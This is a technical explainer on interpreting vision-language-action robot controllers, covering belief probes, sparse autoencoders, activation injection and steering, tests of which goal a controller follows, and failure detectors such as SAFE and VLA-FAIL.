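The display shows the camera image next to the list of facts. A fact turns green when it becomes true and red when it becomes false. After the task, the user can move a slider back along a timeline to see the image and facts at each step.

A hospital's log should keep the probe's original number as well as the 0 or 1, because a reading that fell from 0.99 to 0.55 would still appear as 1. Small error rates also add up. If the screen showed 100 facts and each was right 95% of the time, about five would be wrong in an average frame.

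*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) handles impossible combinations differently. It trains separate probes for an agent's position, whether it has a key and the state of a door, multiplies their probabilities, discards impossible states and rescales the rest. Applied to the earlier log's readings of 95% for the locker and 90% for the technician, with no third possibility, this method would give 68% and 32%. The log should also record that 86% of the probability was on impossible combinations before rescaling, because the final figures don't show how badly the readings disagreed.

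### Does the probe read a belief or the scene?

The labels for Lu and colleagues' probes described the true state of the simulator, and all 50 rollouts were successful. In a successful rollout, the bowl is in the gripper and the controller acts accordingly, so a probe that detected OpenVLA's belief would have scored the same as one that merely picked up the scene from image information passing through the network. The display cannot distinguish the two either, because a scene-reading probe would also produce readings that always match the camera image.

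The difference matters most when the robot is wrong about the scene. Suppose the hospital robot's gripper misses a tube, but the VLA doesn't detect the miss and the arm carries on to the locker. A scene-reading probe would output "no tube", and an engineer might conclude that the VLA had detected the miss and ignored it. They would then look for a fault in how it chooses movements, when the fault was in its perception.

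A test therefore needs runs in which the robot is mistaken. The table shows what each kind of probe should report.

| Gripper holds a tube | Robot acts as if it does | Belief-reading probe | Scene-reading probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |

An engineer would train the probe on the first two kinds of run, leave it unchanged, and apply it to the other two.

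Such runs are not hard to find. In one example from *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a robot fails to grasp a black bowl but still moves its empty gripper towards the plate. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, and a model still reached for the place where it usually stood. Misleading camera angles can also produce such runs. In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026), a vision-language model often concluded that the robot was holding a book that was only near the gripper.

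*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives definitions that could help with labelling. For example, a "transport hallucination" occurs when the closed gripper moves towards the destination without the object. But this definition describes behaviour, which does not prove a false belief. *FoRe* (2026) offers another explanation. In successful demonstrations, the arm's position usually indicates the stage of the task, so a controller may start the transport movement because the arm is in the right position, whatever the gripper holds. A probe might also output "holds a tube" because of the arm's position.

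To rule this out, the engineer needs two more probes, one that receives only the arm's position and one that receives only the image encoder's output. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) similarly trains separate probes on a model's vision encoder and on its language model. If the main probe reports a tube in 34 of 40 missed grasps and the arm-position probe does so in 33, the main probe has added almost nothing. Stronger evidence would come from pairs of missed grasps with nearly the same image and arm position, where the robot tried again in one and carried on in the other. If the main probe's readings differed in line with the robot's behaviour, neither the scene nor the arm's position could easily explain the difference.

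Even a successful probe would not show that the controller used the information. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that probes identified the object named in the instruction almost perfectly in two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, although the robots did not reliably choose that object. The probes used activations from the instruction's words, so they may have recovered little more than the instruction itself.

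*Not All Features Are Created Equal* describes a check for use. If w is the probe's row of weights for a fact, the researcher replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − (w·h/‖w‖²)w

If the robot's movements stay the same after the part of the activations that the probe was reading is removed and the rest is left intact, they did not depend on that part. The controller may still hold the same information elsewhere.

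### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only facts that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each has one meaning. An encoder turns the activations h into a list of features z, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

z = TopK(W<sub>enc</sub>h + b<sub>enc</sub>)

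ĥ = W<sub>dec</sub>z + b<sub>dec</sub>

TopK keeps the largest values and sets the others to zero. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations. Because only a few features can be active at once, the network has to learn recurring patterns. But the features have no names, and an engineer may have to interpret thousands of them.

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) used events in the robot's behaviour to narrow the search for relevant features. The sparse autoencoders for OpenVLA had 32,768 features, with about 64 active at a time. Separately, software marked the moments when the arm's path changed and grouped similar moments using the camera images, the robot's state and task progress. It kept groups, such as grasping or releasing an object, that appeared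 in at least half of a task's rollouts. It then ranked features by how closely their activity matched a brief pulse, a rise or a fall at those moments.

To test the ranking, the researchers set one feature at a time to zero and ran the task again. The table gives success rates averaged over the top few features. Where they tested several layers, it gives the range.

| Part of the model | No change | Features that match events | Most active features overall | Random features |
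|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68% | 49% | 64% | 69% |
| π0.5, vision-language part | 97% | 94–96% | 94–97% | 96% |
| π0.5, action expert | 96% | 0–15% | 0% | 73–96% |

In OpenVLA, a feature's timing predicted its importance better than its average activity did. In π0.5's action expert, which generates the movements, removing almost any highly ranked feature made the robot fail. This shows how fragile that part of the model is, but is little evidence of what the features mean. Removing features chosen for one task also did about as much damage in other tasks, so these features may control movement in general rather than represent a particular belief or subgoal.

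An SAE can rebuild activations accurately and still lose information the robot needs. In one of OpenVLA's middle layers, the SAE captured 99.9% of the variation, but the robot failed every task when the rebuilt activations replaced the originals. The same replacement in the last layer reduced success from 68% to 35%. Jin and colleagues attribute this to OpenVLA's use of discrete movement bins, because a small error can select the wrong bin and the effects build up. π0.5, which produces continuous movements, still succeeded at least 95% of the time with rebuilt activations. The researchers therefore ran their tests on the original activations, adding only the change that editing a feature would make to the rebuilt version.

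Some edits changed how the robot moved without making it fail. Multiplying one feature by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and all 30 attempts succeeded. But the ranking had not picked out that feature, which came from the random sample.

The method also misses some of the events that matter most for reading beliefs, those after which the robot's belief may differ from the scene. For example, a tube can slip from the gripper without changing the arm's path, in which case the software would not mark the moment.

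### Quantities that the robot's actions change

The probes described so far read facts about the present, but an engineer who wants to know whether the robot's next movement will knock over a tube needs to read a future state. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain why this is harder. An attribute such as the language of a text is relatively fixed, so a single set of weights may be enough to read it. The height of a tube, however, changes with the robot's movements, and the same movement can have different effects in different situations.

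Suppose the hospital robot drives 2 m along a corridor without steering. If it is pointing 0.1 radians to the left, it ends up about 0.2 m further left, while the same command takes it about 0.2 m to the right if it is pointing 0.1 radians to the right. A probe that adds a number for the robot's state to a number for the command cannot predict this sideways shift, because the shift depends on heading multiplied by distance.

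Jeong and colleagues write the value of a quantity after a series of movements u as

λ(x)·γ(u)

Here λ(x) is the list of activations in situation x, and γ(u) is a set of weights calculated from the signature, a summary of the movements. The signature includes totals, such as distance driven, and terms that depend on order, such as how much turning came before the driving. They proved that suitable representations exist, to any chosen accuracy, for a broad class of smooth systems over a short enough period. The proof does not show that training will produce one.

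They first tested the idea on a simple simulated vehicle with 671 possible series of movements. They built the representation from the equations of motion, and the probe predicted the vehicle's final sideways position exactly, apart from rounding error. They then tried steering, which means altering activations to push behaviour in a chosen direction. At steering strengths of 0, 4 and 8, the average final position was 0, 0.134 and 0.255. These results confirm the mathematics, but the researchers had designed both the representation and the controller to fit it.

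The harder test used OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that produces eight movements at a time, on a simulated task with two mugs and two plates. At 404 points, the researchers tried the model's own movements and 31 variations. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

| Prediction | White mug, R² | Yellow-and-white mug, R² |
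|---|---|---|
| Current height | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Later height, assuming no change | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Later height, with a change estimated from activations alone | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Later height, with a change estimated from activations multiplied by movements | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Most of the improvement came before the probe received any information about the movements. The model's own movements depend on its activations, and the variations were built around those movements, so the activations already indicated roughly what would happen. Knowing the movements helped more clearly in predicting how far the mugs would move in each direction. R² was 0.66–0.91 from activations alone, 0.80–0.95 when the probe added the effect of the movements to that of the activations, and 0.90–0.98 when it multiplied the two. More flexible networks improved on this by only about 0.03.

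Reading a quantity accurately did not make it easy to control. When the researchers pushed the activations in the direction that the ordinary probe associated with a higher mug, the mug usually ended up about 2 mm lower. Pushing them towards "closer to the plate" left the white mug about 11 mm further away. A better method used the movement-dependent probe to find which movements would raise the mug, then worked backwards through the last part of the network to find the activations that would produce them. This steered the quantity the right way in 138 of 140 test cases and raised the white mug by about 13 mm between the two strongest settings.

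Jeong and colleagues suggest that the model may have been compensating for what it perceived, but they did not test this. If activations that represent a higher mug make the arm lower it, they would work like a belief. Not all the results fit this explanation, since the same change for the yellow-and-white mug moved it 3.5 mm closer to its plate. The study also covered only one task, and 46 of its 50 rollouts succeeded, so it does not settle whether the activations represent the model's belief or only the scene.

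### A language model's map of a grid

Researchers can test a decoded belief more directly when an agent has only a few possible moves. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, to reach a goal on grids between 7 and 15 cells wide. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The researchers trained a probe to identify what a cell contained from the model's activations and the cell's coordinates.

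A linear probe classified 39% of cells correctly, compared with about 70% for a small neural network. Arghal and colleagues took this as a sign that the model stores its map in a nonlinear form. But their linear probe was at a disadvantage because it adds a number computed from the activations to a number computed from the coordinates, so the activations raise or lower the score for "goal" by the same amount in every cell. The additive probe in the mug experiment has the same limitation. A separate linear probe for each cell would have been a fairer test.

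The decoded maps were blurred, with several neighbouring cells marked as the goal, but the best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two cells out on average. The researchers used those guesses to work out the best moves on each decoded map. Of the agent's moves that were wrong on the true grid, an average of 58% were right on the decoded map. A probe that only read the true grid could not account for those moves, so this is some evidence that the maps reflect the model's own errors. However, a map with random mistakes would also match some wrong moves by chance, so the 58% needs to be compared with the match rate for such maps.

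About 87% of all moves were right when judged against the true grid, compared with 82.5% against the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues think reducing a blurred map to single positions may explain the gap. When they allowed several possible positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

The probe's accuracy also depended on when the activations were recorded. It fell from 75% before the model reasoned about its move to 60% afterwards, while the next move became easier to read from the activations. An engineer who recorded only the later activations could wrongly conclude that the model never had a good map.

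The researchers also tried activation injection, replacing the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing the activations in a single layer, at the places where the probes had read the map, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its answer.

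## Finding which goal a learned controller follows

A probe can show that a network contains a piece of information, meaning that someone can recover it from the activations. It can't show that the network uses the information, which would mean that changing the information changes what the robot does.

Suppose the hospital robot's arm puts a tube in the locker, as instructed, while a probe reads "locker" from the activations. The action and the probe reading would be the same if the arm went to the locker whenever the camera showed a tube and an open locker door, regardless of the instruction.

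A high success rate doesn't show which goal a controller follows. *LangForce* (2026) describes a vision-language-action (VLA) model that learned from images alone, without instructions. On 24 simulated tasks, it succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for a model that received instructions. The training and test scenes were so similar that the model could usually infer the task from the image.

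### Making two goals compete

To find out which goal a controller follows, an engineer has to create a case where the goals lead to different movements:

1. Choose a scene that allows both. For example, put a tray and an open locker within the arm's reach, when every demonstration in that scene used the locker.
2. Change one input and keep the others the same. The engineer might tell the arm to use the tray, give it an empty instruction, or move the locker.
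3. Alter the activations, or inject activations recorded in another run. This tests whether a particular part of the network affects the choice.
4. Repeat the test with no change and with a random change of the same size. The first shows what the robot would have done anyway, and the second shows whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.
5. Record where the arm went as well as whether it succeeded. An arm that fails to use the tray may have gone to the locker, or it may have stopped halfway.

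The effect of the instruction is then the difference between two frequencies:

effect = P(tray | told "tray") − P(tray | told "locker")

If the arm uses the tray in 14 of 20 runs when told to and in 3 of 20 when told to use the locker, the effect of the instruction is 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55. An effect of zero would mean that the instruction made no difference in that scene, even if a probe could read the instruction accurately.

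*When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) builds a benchmark, LIBERO-CF, from such cases. It keeps the familiar LIBERO scenes but gives instructions for other tasks that are possible there. VLAs often repeated the behaviour they had learned for the scene. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports the opposite shortcut, in which an instruction can trigger a familiar movement without the model locating the object. An engineer should therefore move the tray as well, to check that the arm follows it.

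### The cheese and the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of this kind. It examined a network with 3.5 million parameters that another team had trained by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in a simulated maze. During training, the cheese was always in a small area at the top right of the maze, so heading for the cheese and heading for the corner earned the same reward. The researchers then studied the network in mazes where the cheese was elsewhere.

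In about 5,000 of these mazes, the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The network reached the cheese in 71% of them and often went towards the corner in the rest. Three distances predicted whether it reached the cheese with 82% accuracy: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. The straight-line distance helped predict this even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, although walls make it irrelevant to the length of the route. So the network had two goals, and the layout of the maze influenced which one it followed.

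About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. The researchers picked out by eye 11 channels whose values were high where the cheese was. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the activations in them with values from other mazes. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, but other information in them also mattered.

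The researchers then changed a single activation out of 32,768, setting one point in channel 55 to +5.5. The network often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and calculated a score for the direct path to each square:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p<sub>t</sub>)<sup>1/t</sup>

Here p₁ to p<sub>t</sub> are the network's probabilities for the correct move at each of the t steps. On 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. For a ten-step path, those scores would mean a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance of making every move correctly. Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to reach. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

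The edits may have changed the network's information about the maze more than its goal. Mini and colleagues subtracted the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Removing this difference during a run often made the network behave as though the cheese were hidden, but adding it did not make the network pursue cheese more. An engineer who saw only the first result might conclude that they had found the network's goal of reaching cheese and could strengthen or weaken it. A similar edit for the corner also worked in only one direction. Adding it made the network more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the network less likely to go there.

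### VLAs without instructions

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* applies these tests to five VLAs in more than 420,000 rollouts, nearly all simulated. In every VLA, a probe on the late layers classified the type of prompt, such as a correct, empty or negated instruction, with over 99% accuracy. Classifying the prompt type is easier than identifying the object named, but the result shows that information about the instruction reached those layers.

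The researchers then removed the instruction. The table shows success rates on the four LIBERO suites with the correct instruction and with an empty one. A dash means the paper gives no comparison.

| Model | Object | Goal | Spatial | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91% → 32% | 93% → 6% | 91% → 55% | 86% → 57% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96% | 98% → 12% | 92% → 58% | – |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60% | 94% → 10% | 98% → 48% | 88% → 28% |
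| SmolVLA | 89% → 0% | – | – | – |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% → 70% | 97% → 0% | – | 83% → 67% |

All ten tasks in the Goal suite share one scene, so the image cannot show which task the robot should do. Every model tested there fell to 12% or less. In the Object suite, the objects vary between tasks, so the image reveals more about the task, and OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed the instruction.

The paper concludes that four of the five models gave the instruction less weight than the scene when the scene alone revealed the task. π0.5 still used the instruction, since it lost about two-thirds of its success on the Object suite without it. SmolVLA was the exception on LIBERO, where it failed all 500 trials without an instruction. But a version of SmolVLA trained for MetaWorld, another set of simulated tasks, succeeded in 82% of easy tasks without an instruction, compared with 85% with one. A model's reliance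 on language therefore depends on its training and the task as well as its design.

An empty instruction is unusual, so a robot may fail because the input confuses it, not because it lacks necessary information. Naming the wrong object is a better test. When the prompt named another object, X-VLA still completed the original task in 60–90% of trials on the Object suite, but in only 4–10% on the Goal suite. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials, so hospital staff could not rely on a spoken prohibition to stop a robot like that.

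### Injecting one task into another

The same study used activation injection to find out what the later parts of the network control. The researchers recorded a successful run of task A, then started task B in its own scene with its own instruction. At every time step t, they replaced the activations in chosen layers ℓ:

H<sub>t</sub><sup>B,ℓ</sup> ← H<sub>t</sub><sup>A,ℓ</sup>

In π0.5, they did this in the last two of the 18 layers of the action expert, at all 50 positions of the movement it was planning. If the movement then resembled task A, the injection had overridden task B. They measured this with the cosine similarity between lists of movement commands, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction:

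Δ<sub>t</sub> = cos(injected, A) − cos(injected, B)

The override rate is how often Δ<sub>t</sub> is above 0.05, excluding ties, which are values between −0.05 and 0.05. For example, similarities of 0.90 to A and 0.30 to B give a difference of 0.60, which counts as an override, while 0.62 and 0.60 give a tie. The next table also shows the rate with ties included, where any difference above zero counts as an override.

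| Model | Override, ties excluded | Override, ties included | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | – | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0% |

Ties made up only 0.3% of steps for π0.5 but 60% for X-VLA, so X-VLA's 99.8% applies to fewer than half of its steps. GR00T's result depended on the measure. Its override rate was 6.7% when the researchers compared the gripper's speed and direction and included ties.

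SmolVLA's 52.1% averages two different results. Injecting faults into its action expert gave 78.6%, and the arm tended to reach for the wrong place. Injecting them into its vision-language part gave 25.6%, and the arm tended to stall until time ran out. The paper suggests suspecting the action expert when a robot moves confidently to the wrong place, and the vision-language part when it never commits to a movement. This rule comes from faults that the researchers introduced, and a real stall could have many other causes, including a safety monitor.

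The 99.6% for π0.5 is weaker evidence about its goals than it seems. The last layers feed directly into the movement, so replacing their activations comes close to playing back recorded commands. According to the paper, the output matches the recorded action exactly if the random numbers from which π0.5 builds its movement are also the same. The injected activations also came from task A's scene, so they held no information about where the objects in task B were.

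### Injection on a real arm

The researchers repeated the test on a UR10e, an industrial arm, after training π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks. Without injection, the arm succeeded in 160 of 210 trials. They recorded the arm putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one, then injected each task while the instruction asked for the other. They also reused the random numbers from the recorded run. The table shows how often the arm did the injected task.

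| Condition | Stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Injected task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random change of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight trials that did not count as moving the toy, the arm still reached for it first but failed to grip it.

In another 50 trials, the researchers moved the object 10–15 cm from where it had been during the recording. The arm went to the old position every time, closing on air or picking up whatever was there. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. The paper describes this behavior as a motor program tied to coordinates.

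Without injection, however, the same model reached the object in its new position. The trials therefore show that the injected activations specify a place in the workspace, but not that π0.5 normally ignores where objects are. The LIBERO-PRO tests, which the paper cites, are better evidence for that because they left the activations alone. In those tests, π0.5's success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38% when researchers moved the objects.

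### Supplying a goal without an instruction

In a more informative experiment, the researchers edited an earlier part of the network, so that the later layers still had to work out the movement from the current scene. They replaced each instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. They then chose a single layer in the part that processes language and added to its activations the average difference between the activations for the true instruction and for the filler.

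| Success at the chosen task | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 93% | 92% | 96% | 91% | 100% |
| Filler | 8% | 0% | 2% | 3% | 20% |
| Filler with goal added | 75% | 52% | 56% | 93% | 27% |
| Filler with random change | 4% | 0% | 3% | 10% | 20% |

Adding the goal restored much of the lost success in four of the five models, and an edit made for a different task did not help. This is good evidence that the four models use these activations to select a task. But the test supplied a goal only when there was no real instruction, so it does not show which one the models would follow if the two conflicted.

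A similar edit in the action expert of π0.5 gave the opposite result. The researchers found 20 of its 1,024 activations that were especially useful for telling four goals apart, with 72% accuracy. They replaced only those 20 with values from another task. In three of the five task pairs they tried, the robot still completed its original task every time, even though the replaced activations had contained information about the goal.

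### Low-error SAEs that ruin performance

Sparse autoencoders need the same kind of behavioural check. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* trained more than 520 of them and tested whether robots still worked when rebuilt activations replaced the originals. One version rebuilt the activations at each position in the planned movement separately, and another rebuilt only their average across all positions.

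| Model | Original activations | Each position rebuilt | Average rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 90% | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95% | 80% | 7% |
| X-VLA | 95% | 51% | 80% |
| SmolVLA | 67% | 67% | 66% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 84% | 80% | 83% |

For π0.5, the averaging version's error was at most 5% of the variation in the activations. But that version learned to rebuild the average, so its error could be low even though averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

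Averaging cannot be the whole explanation, because X-VLA's success nearly halved when the autoencoder rebuilt each position with an error of only 0.8%. The error score measures the size of a mistake, not its effect on the movement. A small mistake can matter a lot if it changes when the gripper closes, and the robot then has to continue from the wrong place.

In three of the models, most of the damage from averaging disappeared when the researchers kept the original activations and added only the change they wanted to test. In one matched comparison on X-VLA, success rose from 3% to 100%. Even with this method, the model may use a feature whose removal has no effect. Removing a single feature made no difference in 28–92% of concept-task pairs, depending on the model, probably because several features carried the same information.

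### Steering speed and height

Steering can also change how a robot carries out a task while the task stays the same. Häon and colleagues looked for parts of a VLA associated with words such as "slow" and "low". Within each layer, a component called the feed-forward network produces a weighted sum:

output = Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(x)w<sub>i</sub>

The vectors w<sub>i</sub> are fixed after training, while the weights f<sub>i</sub>(x) depend on the input x. Each vector raises the probability of some words in the model's vocabulary, so the researchers could list the words whose probability it raises most. They chose groups of vectors whose lists contained the word they wanted, then set the weights of those vectors to a fixed number while the robot worked, which required no further training.

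In simulation on ten long tasks, steering OpenVLA with the "fast" groups moved its gripper about 28% further than steering it with the "slow" ones, averaged over different group sizes and steering strengths. In some settings the effect was close to zero. With the groups for "up", steering the later half of the layers raised the gripper almost as much as steering all of them, while steering the earlier half had little effect.

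They also tested π0-FAST on a real UR5 arm. The training demonstrations for one task included low, medium and high lifts, and those for another included slow, medium and fast movements, but the instructions did not mention these differences. In ten rollouts of each condition, "low" steering gave the lowest lifts and "slow" steering the smallest movements. Both worked better than adding the words to the instruction, and steering six random vectors had little effect. "High" and "fast" steering produced movements much like those without steering, perhaps because the model's normal movements were already high and fast.

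In the speed experiment, the arm carried out only the unsteered commands, while the software calculated the commands the steered models would have given at each moment. The result shows that steering changed the commands, but not that a robot could complete the task while moving slowly. The "slow" group also included vectors for "safe". Häon and colleagues warn that a group may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", which would be very different behaviours in a hospital corridor.

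### Do altered activations reveal normal behaviour?

Injection may put a network in a state that it never reaches in ordinary use, in which case its response might reveal little about how it usually works. Measurements in π0.5 support this objection. In the first of the two injected layers, injected activations had an average distance of 46.9, compared with 18.0 for normal ones, on a measure that accounts for how activations normally vary. Only 0.4% of the injected activations fell within the range that covers 95% of normal ones. The averages were closer, at 32.9 and 20.0, when the normal sample included the tasks that supplied the injected activations. The injected activations came from real runs, but the network would not normally produce them in the other task's scene.

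The random controls answer part of the objection. Random changes of the same size took π0.5 at least as far from its normal range, but its movements resembled task A in only 45.5% of 200 episodes. Meaningless movement should resemble A about half the time, because the comparison offers only two choices. So the content of the injected activations mattered, not just the size of the disturbance. SmolVLA's overall rate of 52.1% is also close to half, so it is weak evidence that SmolVLA followed task A, although the random control used π0.5.

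The researchers also mixed the two sets of activations. With a quarter of task A's activations and three-quarters of task B's, π0.5 followed task A in 4 of 35 episodes. With half of each, it did so in 34 of 35. But a high override rate does not show that the robot carried out task A from start to finish, because the rate fell only from 100% to 87% when the researchers shuffled the order of the recorded steps before injecting them.

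None of these controls shows that the network would make the same choice without injection. Changing the instruction or moving an object mostly avoids this problem, because the network computes its own activations from a scene and instruction it could really receive. Engineers can use those tests to find which goal the robot follows, then use small edits to find the part of the network responsible.

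### What a goal display can claim

Suppose the hospital robot's screen shows "goal: follow the instruction" because a probe decoded "locker" from the network's activations. The network may represent the instruction even though something else caused the arm to move, in which case the screen gives the wrong reason for the movement. Staff won't notice the error as long as they only ask for the locker. The first time they ask for the tray, the probe may correctly decode "tray" while the arm still goes to the locker.

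The wording on the screen should match the test behind it:

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| A probe reads the instruction | "Instruction detected: tray" |
| Changing the instruction changes the destination | "In tests of this scene, the instruction affected the destination" |
| Editing particular activations changes the destination, and random edits do not | "In tests, this internal signal affected the destination" |

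Even the last two describe past tests, not the cause of the current movement. An arm that uses the tray in 14 of 20 runs when told to still goes elsewhere or fails in the other six. The log should therefore keep the test result, the scene and the controller version next to the probe's reading. Engineers would need to repeat the test after retraining, since one version of SmolVLA failed every task without an instruction and another hardly needed one on easy tasks.

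## Warning of failure from a controller's activations

An operator often needs to know only whether a robot's current attempt is about to fail, not which goal it is following. A failure detector estimates whether failure is imminent from the controller's activations while the robot works. Engineers usually train the detector on recorded rollouts, much as they would train a probe.

### From activations to a score

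Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, wanted a single detector that would work across many tasks, including tasks for which nobody had recorded any failures. The simpler of their two versions works as follows:

1. At each step t, the software takes activations from the last layer of the VLA and combines them into one list, e<sub>t</sub>.
2. A two-layer network g turns the list into a single number, and the function σ converts that into a value between 0 and 1.
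3. The software adds the value to those from all earlier steps:

s<sub>t</sub> = σ(g(e<sub>1</sub>)) + … + σ(g(e<sub>t</sub>))

Training pushes the score s<sub>t</sub> up at every step of a failed run and down at every step of a successful one, so people only have to label each run as a success or a failure. The other version uses an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next, and gives a score between 0 and 1. Either version adds less than a millisecond per step. Drawing ten sample movements to see how much they differ made π0 about 1.5 times slower than drawing one.

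### A threshold that changes with time

The running total never falls, so even a successful run has a higher score at the end than at the start. A fixed threshold high enough for the last step would miss early signs of trouble. Gu and colleagues therefore used a form of conformal prediction that gives each step its own threshold. In outline:

1. Use some successful runs to calculate the average score μ<sub>t</sub> and the typical spread w<sub>t</sub> at each step.
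2. For each of a second group of successful runs, find the largest value that (s<sub>t</sub> − μ<sub>t</sub>)/w<sub>t</sub> reaches at any step.
3. Sort these values and pick one by rank, as in the laboratory example, to match the chosen false-alarm rate.
4. Call that value k and set the threshold to μ<sub>t</sub> + kw<sub>t</sub>.

The table shows an invented example with k = 2.

| Step | Average score of successful runs | Spread | Threshold |
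|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 50 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 100 | 7 | 1.5 | 10 |

A score of 5 would raise an alarm at step 10 but not at step 50.

With a chosen false-alarm rate of 10%, at least 90% of successful runs will stay below the threshold from start to finish, provided new runs resemble the old ones. The method doesn't limit how many failures the detector misses, because it uses no failed runs. False alarms can also exceed the chosen rate on new tasks. This happened in three of five set-ups when Gu and colleagues set the threshold on one group of tasks and applied it to others.

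### How well scores rank failures

AUROC measures how well a detector's scores separate failures from successes. It stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of failures caught against the share of successes that raise a false alarm, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area has a simple meaning:

AUROC = P(a random failure scores higher than a random success)

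A tied pair counts as half. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.4 and three successes score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the failure scores higher in five of the six failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Gu and colleagues ran three VLAs on ten long LIBERO tasks, keeping three tasks out of training. They also tested a reimplementation of π0 in another simulator, SimplerEnv, and π0-FAST on a real Franka arm. The arm did 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each, and they again kept three tasks for testing. The table compares the AUROC of the simpler detector with that of a score based on the average probability of the controller's action tokens.

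| Controller and setting | SAFE, seen tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks | Token probability, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.74 | 0.73 | – |
| π0 reimplementation, SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 | – |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The activations hold more information about failure than the token probabilities do. But on unseen tasks with the real arm, a failed attempt ranked above a successful one in only about two of every three pairs. Gu and colleagues suggest that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

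Run length also reveals the outcome in LIBERO, because the simulator stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds, so failed runs always last longest. A detector that only counted steps would get a perfect AUROC. The researchers avoided this by scoring every run of a task at the step where that task's shortest run ended. A detector trained on a hospital's delivery records should have a similar safeguard, because late deliveries last longer by definition.

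### What the 2026 detectors add

SAFE needs recorded failures, and a hospital can't have its robots drop blood samples to supply them. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, used no failure data. One half of their detector measures how far the last-layer activations h are from those that the training demonstrations produced:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀΣ<sup>−1</sup>(h − μ)

Here μ is the average of the training activations and Σ describes how they vary together. For a single activation, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a value of 3.5 gives d = 3 and d² = 9.

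The other measure compares successive plans. Many VLAs plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. The software measures the distance between the gripper positions in the two plans, adjusts for the speed of the movement, and smooths the result because a robot may have a good reason to change its plan once. An alarm sounds if either measure passes its threshold.

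Comparing plans and measuring distance each catch failures that the other misses. Seligmann and colleagues scored detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are right and recall is the share of failures caught. With a VLA called X-VLA on a block task that required precision, comparing plans scored 0.92, distance 0.83 and the combination 0.86. On a longer task with a drawer, the scores were 0.83, 0.90 and 0.91, in the same order. The combination isn't always the best choice for one task, but it is safer when the task is not known in advance.

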